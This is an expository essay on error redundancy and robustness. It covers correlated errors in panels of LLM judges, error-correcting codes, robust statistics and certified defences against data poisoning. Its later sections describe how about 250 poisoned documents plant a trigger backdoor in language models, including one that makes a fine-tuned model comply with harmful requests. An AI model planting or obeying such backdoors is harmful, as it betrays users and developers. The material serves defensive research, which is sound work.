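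The best single model often does as well as the panel. Kohli's best judge nearly tied with the panel on the first dataset (71.8%) and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These comparisons somewhat favor the single model, because identifying the best model requires an answer key.

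More sophisticated ways of combining votes did little for the accuracy of Kohli's panels. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the first dataset, slightly below a plain majority. Across four datasets, neither that method nor weighting votes by known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panels and independent voters.

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in statistical tests. Ten judges who each compare two systems on the same 100 examples produce 1,000 votes, but treating these as 1,000 independent observations exaggerates the evidence. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, doing so produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when the researchers counted each example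 once.

Errors in forecasts are even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, though, and unforeseeable events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Humans share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on his own datasets are worth four to six independent ones, and The Alignment Project, a research fund, warns that the biases of people who oversee AI are highly correlated.

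Changing how many votes a panel requires can help more than adding judges. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four approve-or-reject tasks, including code review and fact-checking. A panel should require more approvals when a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. Choosing the threshold this way cut the average loss by 13% compared with majority voting, even when errors were wrongly assumed to be independent. Accounting for correlations between errors cut another 3% of the original loss.

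### Asking one model many times

A cheaper approach, called self-consistency, samples several answers from one model and keeps the most common. For any given question, the samples are independent and each has the same chance of being right. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, a majority of 11 samples is right 75% of the time. If its chance is 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong.

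When a question has many possible answers, voting can still pick the right one even if a model is right only 40% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that letting models reason before answering makes their wrong answers less scattered. In all ten comparisons, across 74,944 samples, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, voting over 64 samples was less accurate than taking a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested.

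On Li and Hai's approve-or-reject tasks, repeated samples from one model were nearly identical. The median correlation between the samples' underlying scores was 1.00, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the loss. Different models added some information, but the benefit was limited under Li and Hai's simplest statistical model. If 80%-accurate judges were as correlated as the average they measured between open-weight models from different families, an unlimited panel would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

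Other models can still help choose among one model's answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate solutions per problem from one strong model and had a panel of different models choose among them. The panel beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) also found that a second model can improve on a weaker model's majority answer, but it did not establish that this beats using the more accurate model alone.

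## Can error-correcting codes protect the answers?

Asking the same question many times and taking a vote is the simplest kind of redundancy, but it is wasteful. Engineers who send data over noisy channels use error-correcting codes to get the same protection with far fewer extra symbols. These codes work because the sender has the right message and encodes it before the channel can corrupt it. A system that asks a person or a website for a fact has no such sender, so any redundancy has to come from the questions it asks.

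### Minimum distance

A code turns a message of k symbols into a longer codeword of n symbols. The distance between two words of length n is the number of places where they differ, and the code's minimum distance d is the smallest distance between any two codewords. A receiver who gets a damaged codeword picks the codeword nearest to it. If e symbols are wrong, the damaged word is at distance e from the right codeword and at least d − e from every other one, so the receiver picks correctly whenever e is less than d − e. The code therefore corrects any pattern of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. With more errors, the damaged word can be as close to a wrong codeword as to the right one, or closer.

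Reed–Solomon codes, which protect CDs and QR codes, treat the message as the coefficients of a polynomial. To send 7 symbols, the sender uses them as c₀ to c₆ in p(z) = c₀ + c₁z + … + c₆z⁶ and transmits the values of p at 15 different points. The arithmetic uses a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, so the values never grow too large to send. Two different polynomials of degree 6 or less can agree at no more than 6 points, because their difference has at most 6 roots. Their codewords therefore differ in at least 15 − 6 = 9 places, so d is 9 and the code corrects any four errors.

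Plain repetition needs 63 symbols to protect seven symbols against any four errors. All four errors could fall on copies of one symbol, so the sender would have to transmit each symbol nine times. Trevisan (2004) proves in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* that a code with k message symbols, n transmitted symbols and minimum distance d must have k ≤ n − d + 1, so no code can correct four errors here with fewer than 15 symbols. If each symbol is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the rest, more than four of the 15-symbol code's symbols are wrong about 0.06% of the time. Sending three copies of each symbol takes 21 symbols, and about 5% of the time at least one of the seven lacks a correct majority.

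### Facts arrive already wrong

An error-correcting code protects an answer only from errors that occur after encoding. Suppose a web page gives the wrong year, 1492, for the duchy of Châtellerault. A system can encode 1492 with a good code, lose a quarter of the symbols to noise and still recover 1492. This is useful for storage, but it doesn't correct the web page's error.

Asking the source for the check symbols doesn't get around this. Suppose a system asks someone three yes-or-no questions, then asks whether the number of yeses among them is odd. A person who is wrong about the second question will probably work out the fourth answer from the same mistaken belief. The four answers then form a valid codeword for the wrong message.

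Sometimes, though, a source encoded its data before the error occurred. If a statistics office prints a table with row and column totals and somebody later miscopies one figure, one row and one column no longer add up. The wrong figure is where they cross, and the reader can work out the right value from either total. If the office had the figure wrong to begin with, the totals would include the mistake and the table would still add up.

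### Codes made of questions

A designer can also choose questions whose correct answers form a codeword without anyone encoding them. Dietterich and Bakiri did this for classification in 1995 with error-correcting output coding. There are 15 ways to divide five categories into two groups, and the designer trains one yes-or-no classifier for each. Every category has its own list of 15 correct answers. Any two of these lists differ in 8 places, because 8 of the divisions separate the two categories. If the designer picks the category whose list is closest to the classifiers' answers, the choice is right even when any three classifiers are wrong.

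In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each classifier's estimate and measured how much more often the combination erred than an ideal classifier would. When the noise is independent, this excess error shrinks exponentially as the code's minimum distance grows. But classifiers may share noise tied to particular categories. For example, something that makes a husky look like a wolf may mislead every classifier that separates the two. With this shared noise, the excess error never falls below a fixed level, whatever code the designer picks. On real image data with many classes, the excess error fell as the distance increased, then levelled off at a moderate distance.

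### Correcting a function with its own answers

Codes help most when known equations link the answers to different questions. Suppose a program g should compute f(x) = 37x, where all arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The program is wrong on up to 10% of inputs, and always on the same ones. Since f is linear, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, turned this kind of equation into a method of self-correction:

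1. Pick r at random.
2. Ask for g(x + r) and g(r).
3. Subtract the second answer from the first.
4. Repeat with a fresh r each time, and take the most common result.

Say we want f(5), which is 84, but g returns 12 for that input. With r = 20, we ask for g(25) and g(20) and get 16 and 33, both correct. The difference is −17, which is 84 modulo 101.

The number r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so x + r is too. Each query has at most a 10% chance of landing on an input that g gets wrong. An attempt makes two queries, so it fails at most 20% of the time. Adding the two probabilities gives a valid bound even though the queries are related. Each attempt uses a fresh r, so the attempts are independent, and a majority vote over 21 of them is wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

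This holds for every x, including those that g always gets wrong. Querying g(5) a thousand times would return 12 every time, whereas self-correction turns this systematic error into random errors that a vote can remove. An adversary may even choose which 10% of inputs g gets wrong, as long as it does so before we pick r. If it can see both queries and change its answers, it can subtract r from x + r to find x, then falsify the result.

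For functions with yes-or-no values, the method stops working when g is wrong on a quarter of inputs. Trevisan shows that if a share δ of the values is wrong, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is more than one half only if δ is below a quarter. The same limit follows from the code's minimum distance. Two different linear functions of a list of bits disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the tables of values of these functions form a code whose minimum distance is half its length. A code is guaranteed to correct errors only when they number fewer than half its minimum distance, which here is a quarter of the table.

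We also need evidence that g is right on most inputs. One test picks random x₁ and x₂ and checks whether g(x₁) + g(x₂) = g(x₁ + x₂). Its failure rate is roughly proportional to the share of inputs on which g differs from the nearest linear function, a result that *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) formalises. But a program that always computes 38x instead of 37x passes every time, because 38x is also linear. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second test that catches this mistake by checking how g changes when its input goes up by one. For this test, the tester has to know something about the right answer, in our example that g(z + 1) should equal g(z) + 37.

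Self-correction works for any function that is random self-reducible. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) defines such a function f as one where f(x) can be computed quickly from the values of f at other inputs, each uniformly random on its own. Warmbrand lists integer multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication over finite fields among these functions.

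### Polynomials and locally decodable codes

In 1990 Richard Lipton extended self-correction to polynomials of low degree. To find p(a) for a polynomial of degree t in many variables, draw a random line through the point a and ask for the value of p at t + 1 other points on it. Along the line, p is a polynomial of degree at most t in a single variable, so these values determine it everywhere, including at a. If t is 2 and the answers at the first three evenly spaced points after a are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

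p(a) = 3p₁ − 3p₂ + p₃.

Each point is uniformly random on its own, so if 10% of values are wrong, an attempt with three queries fails at most 30% of the time. A polynomial of degree 4 takes five queries, which raises the bound to 50%, and a vote over attempts is no longer sure to work. Trevisan's remedy for a polynomial p of degree t is to query 3t points on a line instead of t + 1. The values of p along a line form a Reed–Solomon codeword, so we can correct up to t − 1 errors among the 3t values. If fewer than one value in twelve is wrong, an attempt then succeeds at least three quarters of the time, whatever the degree.

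Locally decodable codes apply the same idea to stored data. A reader can recover any one symbol of the message from a damaged codeword, with high probability, by querying only a few positions. The code made of tables of linear functions needs just two queries, but it encodes k bits as 2ᵏ, so a 30-bit message becomes more than a billion bits. The length of every binary two-query code grows exponentially with the length of the message. Other codes are only a constant factor longer than the message but require many more queries.

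All these codes work only if the message being encoded is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, so that computations using the database take less computing to check. However, the polynomial reproduces any errors in the database.

### Rewording the question

Questions in ordinary language rarely come with equations. The closest substitutes are paraphrases, negations and logically equivalent questions. Researchers have measured how language models' errors change across them.

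Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions along with checked paraphrases of each, and turned off random sampling so that only the wording varied. The models were older ones. One of them, GPT-4.1, gave answers whose grades changed with the wording for 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports similar instability on multiple-choice tests, where only a minority of models consistently chose the same option across a question and its five paraphrases.

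Voting over the differently worded versions hardly helped, although a vote might be expected to correct errors that change with the wording. On SimpleQA, it raised GPT-4.1 from 38.3% to 38.4% and lowered GPT-4o from 19.8% to 16.3%. Of the 52 combinations of model and test, 5 gained more than one percentage point and 27 lost more than one. The scoring is a little unfair to voting because it lumps different wrong answers together, counting the vote as right only if "correct" is the most common grade. Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often.

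Logically equivalent versions of a question can be harder than the original. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the originals right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of questions. Putting a sentence into the passive voice barely affected accuracy. The worst variant was the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The model got both the original and this variant right only 72.4% of the time. A vote that gives such variants equal weight could easily be less accurate than asking the original question alone.

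Other errors persist across the variants. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". These included 24 of the 50 originals and 38 of the 50 double negations.

Asking a question and its opposite is a simple way to catch errors, because a yes to both proves that one of the answers is wrong. But models have trouble with negation itself. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed their answers on only 29% to 63% of questions when the questions were negated. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced such mistakes in open-weight models to shortcuts in the late layers, even though other components handle the negation correctly. A model may therefore contradict itself because it mishandled the word "not", rather than because it didn't know the fact.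 Questions phrased like "Is it not correct that…?" can also encourage a model to agree with the questioner, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

### Questions that constrain each other

Logic can also link the answers to different questions. In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen (2026) treat every list of answers that obeys the known rules as a codeword, and correct errors by picking the codeword nearest to the answers received. Suppose a system asks whether someone was born in Paris, in France and in Europe, and the right answer is yes each time. Whether this method can correct a single error depends on which answer is wrong.

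| Wrong answer | Paris, France, Europe | Nearest consistent list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | Corrected |
| France | yes, no, yes | tie between yes, yes, yes and no, no, yes | Detected, but not corrected |
| Paris | no, yes, yes | no, yes, yes | Not detected |

Gui and Shen prove that when each rule links two facts, as here, this method corrects a single error if accepting the wrong answer would require changing at least two others. This result covers a wrong "no" to whether the person was born in Europe, because accepting it would mean changing the answers about France and Paris to "no" as well. It doesn't cover a wrong "no" about Paris, which requires no other answer to change.

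More densely linked answers let a system correct more errors. For example, if ten citation records all describe the same paper, a system can ask whether each of the 45 pairs matches. If one record described a different paper, nine answers would change. Any other grouping would change more, so the system can correct any four errors, like the Reed–Solomon code above. In practice, many systems use the links to save money by skipping questions that earlier answers settle. This removes the redundancy and can spread errors. In Gui and Shen's simulation of 100 matching records with 10% of answers wrong, skipping questions left 17% of pairs wrongly separated under one order of questions and 46% under another.

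Correcting four errors out of 45 also assumes that the errors are scattered across pairs. If one record has a garbled title, a model may get all nine comparisons with it wrong, and the full list of answers will still be consistent. Errors do cluster in real data. On citation records, a small language model made errors on 2.2% of the comparisons that determined the result when the most similar pairs came first, but on 8.6% when the order was random.

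### Why rewording is weaker than self-correction

In self-correction, each query is equally likely to be any input, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is the source's average error rate, even when the source is always wrong about x. A paraphrase, however, asks about the same fact as the original question. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will say so in any wording, so their error rate on this question is close to 100%, even if they are wrong about only 10% of capitals. Paraphrasing can remove errors that depend on the wording, but not those caused by a false belief. Paraphrases also don't always keep the exact meaning of the question. Human annotators who checked the paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing as the original.

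Making a factual question linear doesn't correct a wrong fact if the model computes its answers from that fact. Suppose a system finds a town's population by asking a model for the total population of a random set of towns, first with the town and then without it, and subtracting. If the model has the wrong figure for the town but adds correctly, it will get every total that includes the town wrong. That is half of all possible sets, well beyond what self-correction can repair. The totals are also consistent with each other, so they pass the linearity test, and the subtraction returns the same wrong figure. The method could work if the totals came from somewhere other than the model's figures for single towns, such as a census that counted whole regions separately.

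## What changes when the result is a number or a trained model?

A wrong input either flips a yes-or-no conclusion or leaves it unchanged, but it can shift a number slightly. Suppose a system looks up a town's population on seven pages and finds 46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 and 54 thousand. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 50 thousand. The table shows what happens if an adversary replaces the lowest figures with 5,400 thousand.

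| Figures replaced | Mean (thousands) | Median (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 815 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,579 | 52 |
| 3 | 2,344 | 54 |
| 4 | 3,108 | 5,400 |

A single corrupted page can move the mean as far as the adversary likes, while the median stays within the range of the original figures until four of the seven are wrong. Statisticians call the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth its breakdown point. With n values, it is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median. No useful estimate can do much better than one half, because if half the pages give about 50 and the other half give about 5,400, the figures alone can't show which half is right.

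The median still moved from 50 to 54 before it broke down. A numerical result is therefore rarely ε-robust in the strict sense that no ε-fraction of errors can change it. The usual guarantee only limits how far errors can move the result, but that is often enough. If the question is whether the town has more than 40,000 people, any three of the seven figures can be wrong and the median still gives the right answer.

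When all the data are good and bell-shaped, the median needs about 57% more values than the mean to be equally precise. The trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one figure from each end of the town's list gives a trimmed mean of 50 before the attack, 51.2 after one replacement and 1,121 after two.

Another compromise, the median of means, splits the data into groups at random, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With 21 groups, ten corrupted values can spoil at most ten averages, so the result stays within the range of the other eleven. Using more groups protects against more corrupted values but makes each average noisier.

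### An error that more data cannot remove

In Huber's contamination model, each value comes with probability 1 − ε from the distribution of interest and with probability ε from one the adversary chooses. This adversary is weaker than the one in the strong contamination model because it cannot see the good values or delete any of them. It can still cause an error that no amount of data removes.

Suppose the good values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 10%. Two such curves with means 0.28 apart overlap so much that the adversary can add bad values to each and make the two mixtures identical. Nobody can tell from the data which curve is the real one, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. With unlimited data, the median is never off by more than 0.14 in this model, so no other method has a smaller worst-case error. If adult heights have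 a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the unavoidable error is about one centimetre, even in a survey of a billion people.

For bell curves, the unavoidable error is proportional to ε. It can be much larger if rare, extreme values make up a large part of the mean. Suppose one insured driver in a hundred claims £10,000 and the rest claim nothing, so the average claim is £100. An adversary who can alter 1% of the records can change every claim to zero. The data then look the same whether the true average is £100 or £0, so any estimate must be off by at least £50 in one of the two cases. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, the unavoidable error is of order √ε standard deviations when analysts know only a limit on the variance. The trimmed mean achieves this error.

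### Averaging long lists of numbers

At each step of training a model, the training program computes a list of changes for each example, with one number for every parameter in the model, and averages these very long lists. A robust average would make training more robust, but robust averages are harder to find when each data point is a long list.

One obvious method is to take a separate median for each number in the list. At ε = 10%, each median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations. If all d medians are off by that much, the total error is 0.14√d standard deviations by Pythagoras' theorem, which is 1.4 for 100 numbers and 14 for 10,000.

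Deleting the points far from the rest does not work either. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary data point is about 100 standard deviations from the mean, because thousands of small deviations add up. An adversary can place 10% of the points 100 standard deviations away, all in the same direction. None is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 10 standard deviations. The statistician John Tukey generalised the median in a way that keeps the error near ε in any number of dimensions. But computing his version requires considering every direction at once, which is NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist.

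Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues got around this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Their method, called filtering, relies on the fact that bad points can move the mean far only if they agree on a direction, and in doing so they stretch the data in that direction. For example, if 10% of the points are to move the mean by one standard deviation, they must lie ten standard deviations out on average. This raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 10, which is easy to detect. The algorithm works as follows:

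1. Compute the mean of the points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what good data would show, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than good data would produce, and delete those points.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining points.

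Filtering deletes some good points, but more than two thirds of the points it deletes in each round are bad, so the data get cleaner. It may leave bad points that lie in scattered directions, but these are harmless because their effects mostly cancel. For bell-shaped data, the final error is of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions, d. Ignoring constants, the guarantee requires about d/ε² data points, or a million when d = 10,000 and ε = 10%. It also requires knowing how much the good data should vary.

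The theory did not work well in practice at first. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its steps were too conservative. An improved version worked in hundreds of dimensions, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model, and recovered the map of Europe from genetic data that the researchers had contaminated. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) describes a case with several clusters of outliers where filtering may delete many good points.

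### When most of the data are bad

If most of the data are corrupted, no single estimate is reliable, but a short list of estimates can include a good one. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) assume that a fraction α of the data is good and the rest could be anything. Bad data that resemble the good data shift the answer only a little, while very different bad data form separate clusters. As with the groups of raters in Steinhardt and colleagues' work on crowds, at most 1/α clusters can be as large as the good one. An algorithm can therefore return one candidate for each cluster of that size and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth, an approach called list-decodable learning.

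When estimating a mean, the best candidate is within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the good data in any direction. With 20% good data (α = 0.2), that is about 2.2σ. This estimate is rough, but it does not get worse in higher dimensions. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) lists ten later papers with list-decodable algorithms for basic statistical problems.

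A few trusted data points can then pick out the right candidate, as the manager's own ratings did for the crowd. If each trusted point rules out about half of the remaining candidates, ten points are enough to choose among 1,000. In general, the number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The trusted points must come from the same population as the good data, because a biased set could select the wrong candidate.

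Charikar and colleagues also show the reverse, that a method that needs k trusted points can produce a list of candidate answers when none are available. The method is run repeatedly, each time treating k random points from the untrusted data as trusted. If a fraction α of the data is good, all k points are good with probability αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ runs will probably include one that used only good points. With 20% good data and k = 3, the list has about 125 candidates.

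### One model for each part of the data

With a trained model, the practical question is whether its answer to a particular input would change if some of its training data were different. Nobody can retrain a model for every possible corruption to find out. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the need to do so:

1. Divide the training examples into k parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
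2. Train a separate model on each part, fixing the order of the examples and the random seed so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. To classify a new input, take the answer that the most models give.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. The certificate for votes therefore guarantees the answer against any number of changes up to half the lead. If 141 of 250 models classify a photograph as a cat and 60 as a dog, the lead is 81, so up to 40 additions or removals cannot change the answer. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part.

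The drawback is that each model learns from only 1/k of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten categories). The last column gives the largest number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
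| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10, only labels at risk | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the MNIST data could be split among thousands of models. On CIFAR-10 the method tolerated only nine changes, or about 0.02% of the data, and using more models made each one so inaccurate that the lead shrank. The last row covers an adversary who can change labels but not photographs. Every model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and only the labels have to be split among the models.

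The certificate also covers backdoors, in which poisoned training data make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already work on a model trained on clean data.

Later researchers got more out of the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a pattern limiting how many votes one example can affect. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. This makes use of the models that favoured neither, which a plain vote wastes, and usually widens the lead. Adding the run-off to the method that reuses examples raised the share of images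 that were both correct and certified by up to 4.8 percentage points. In some cases, a run-off between models trained on separate parts of the data beat the method that reuses examples with about a thirty-second of the training compute.

### The lethal dose conjecture

These improvements may be close to a limit. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, then with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones.

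The reasoning is that when one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. Even the most efficient learner, which needs n examples, therefore cannot rely on getting a clean sample. Partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit. Splitting N training examples into N/n parts gives each model the n examples it needs, and the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/n.

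Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simple tasks:

- **Matching labels to groups.** The learner can already sort inputs into k groups and has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any defence.
- **Memorising unrelated facts.** There are m inputs, and knowing the label of one reveals nothing about the others. The learner needs on the order of m examples, and the lethal share is about 1/m.
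- **Telling bell-shaped clusters apart.** Each class is a cloud of points around an unknown centre. The closer an input lies to the midpoint between two centres, the more examples the learner needs and the less poison it can tolerate.

In the memorising task, an adversary can do damage by corrupting a very small share of the data. Suppose a training set has 100,000 records about 10,000 unrelated phone numbers, with ten records for each. An adversary who alters all ten records for one number, or 0.01% of the data, controls what any learner can find out about that number, because the other 99,990 records contain no information about it.

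*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a closely related theorem for yes-or-no classification. The adversary knows which test case it wants the learner to get wrong, and can replace a fraction ε of the training data. If the set of rules the learner can choose from includes a perfect one, the best achievable error rate is proportional to dε, where d is the set's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. A learner with a larger d needs more data and is easier to poison. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01%, the error rate is about 1%, ignoring constants.

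If no rule in the repertoire is perfect, the adversary can do more damage. Hanneke and colleagues show that for any deterministic learner, some attack raises the error to at least twice that of the best rule. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds that randomized learners can keep the extra error to the order of √(dε).

All these results concern attacks on one chosen test case. An adversary who wants to make a model worse in general may need more poisoned data, because data that corrupt one answer may not affect another. For this reason, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of untargeted attacks.

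The conjecture also suggests that learners needing less data can tolerate more poisoned data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on altered copies of each image, a standard way to learn more from few examples. Partition aggregation then tolerated about twice as many changes to the training data on CIFAR-10, and more than three times as many on a set of German traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

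### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Developers usually train one language model on all their data, without any such vote. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model trained this way. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more data, at a standard ratio of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Into the clean text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

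With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the attack worked on the larger model with a share more than 20 times smaller.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training stage that follows, gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, and used poisoned examples to teach it to comply when a prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

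A likely reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger. In the phone-number example, the trigger is like a number with no genuine records, so nothing contradicts the false ones. More clean data would dilute an attack on a common fact, but it wouldn't teach the model how to respond to a made-up phrase. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. This helps the attacker if one model trains on all the data at once, but it helps the defender under partition aggregation, because each model can learn from a smaller part of the data.

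The experiments by Souly and colleagues do not show whether the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, switching languages or complying with requests. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

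These results are consistent with guarantees stated as fractions. A training method guaranteed to tolerate 0.1% poisoned tokens would withstand 260 million of them in a dataset of 260 billion, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained. But ordinary training has no such guarantee, and the share it tolerates seems to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. A percentage measured on a small model can therefore greatly overstate what a large one will tolerate. For pretraining data, it is safer to state how many documents an attacker would need.

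Partition aggregation also protects against only a limited number of changes, at most k/2 for k models. Certifying an answer against 250 added documents therefore requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant.

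The method is more practical for fine-tuning, because every model can start from the same pretrained one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The vote was right about which tool to use 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the vote's result. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. This guarantee does not cover poison in the pretraining data, which would affect all 500 models.

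### Wrong preference labels

Developers also fine-tune chatbots on human comparisons between pairs of responses, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback or through a simpler method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a second model to predict annotators' choices. Both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a score r and an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

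1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose annotators would prefer A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), and the estimated gap falls to about 1.05. Random flips at a rate below one half weaken the recorded preferences but do not reverse them. Someone who knows the flip rate can undo the effect by subtracting 20 percentage points from the recorded share and dividing by 0.6, which gives 90% again. But this correction magnifies random noise. Reaching the same precision as with unflipped labels takes about six times as many labels in this example, and always at least 2.7 times as many at this flip rate.

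*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) notes that alignment gets worse as the share of wrong labels rises, and describes several versions of DPO designed to limit the damage. One replaces each hard label with a probability, so a single wrong label has less influence. Another reweights the training objective to cancel the expected effect of flipped labels, much like the correction above. Others give less weight to comparisons the model is uncertain about, or try to find and fix wrong labels.

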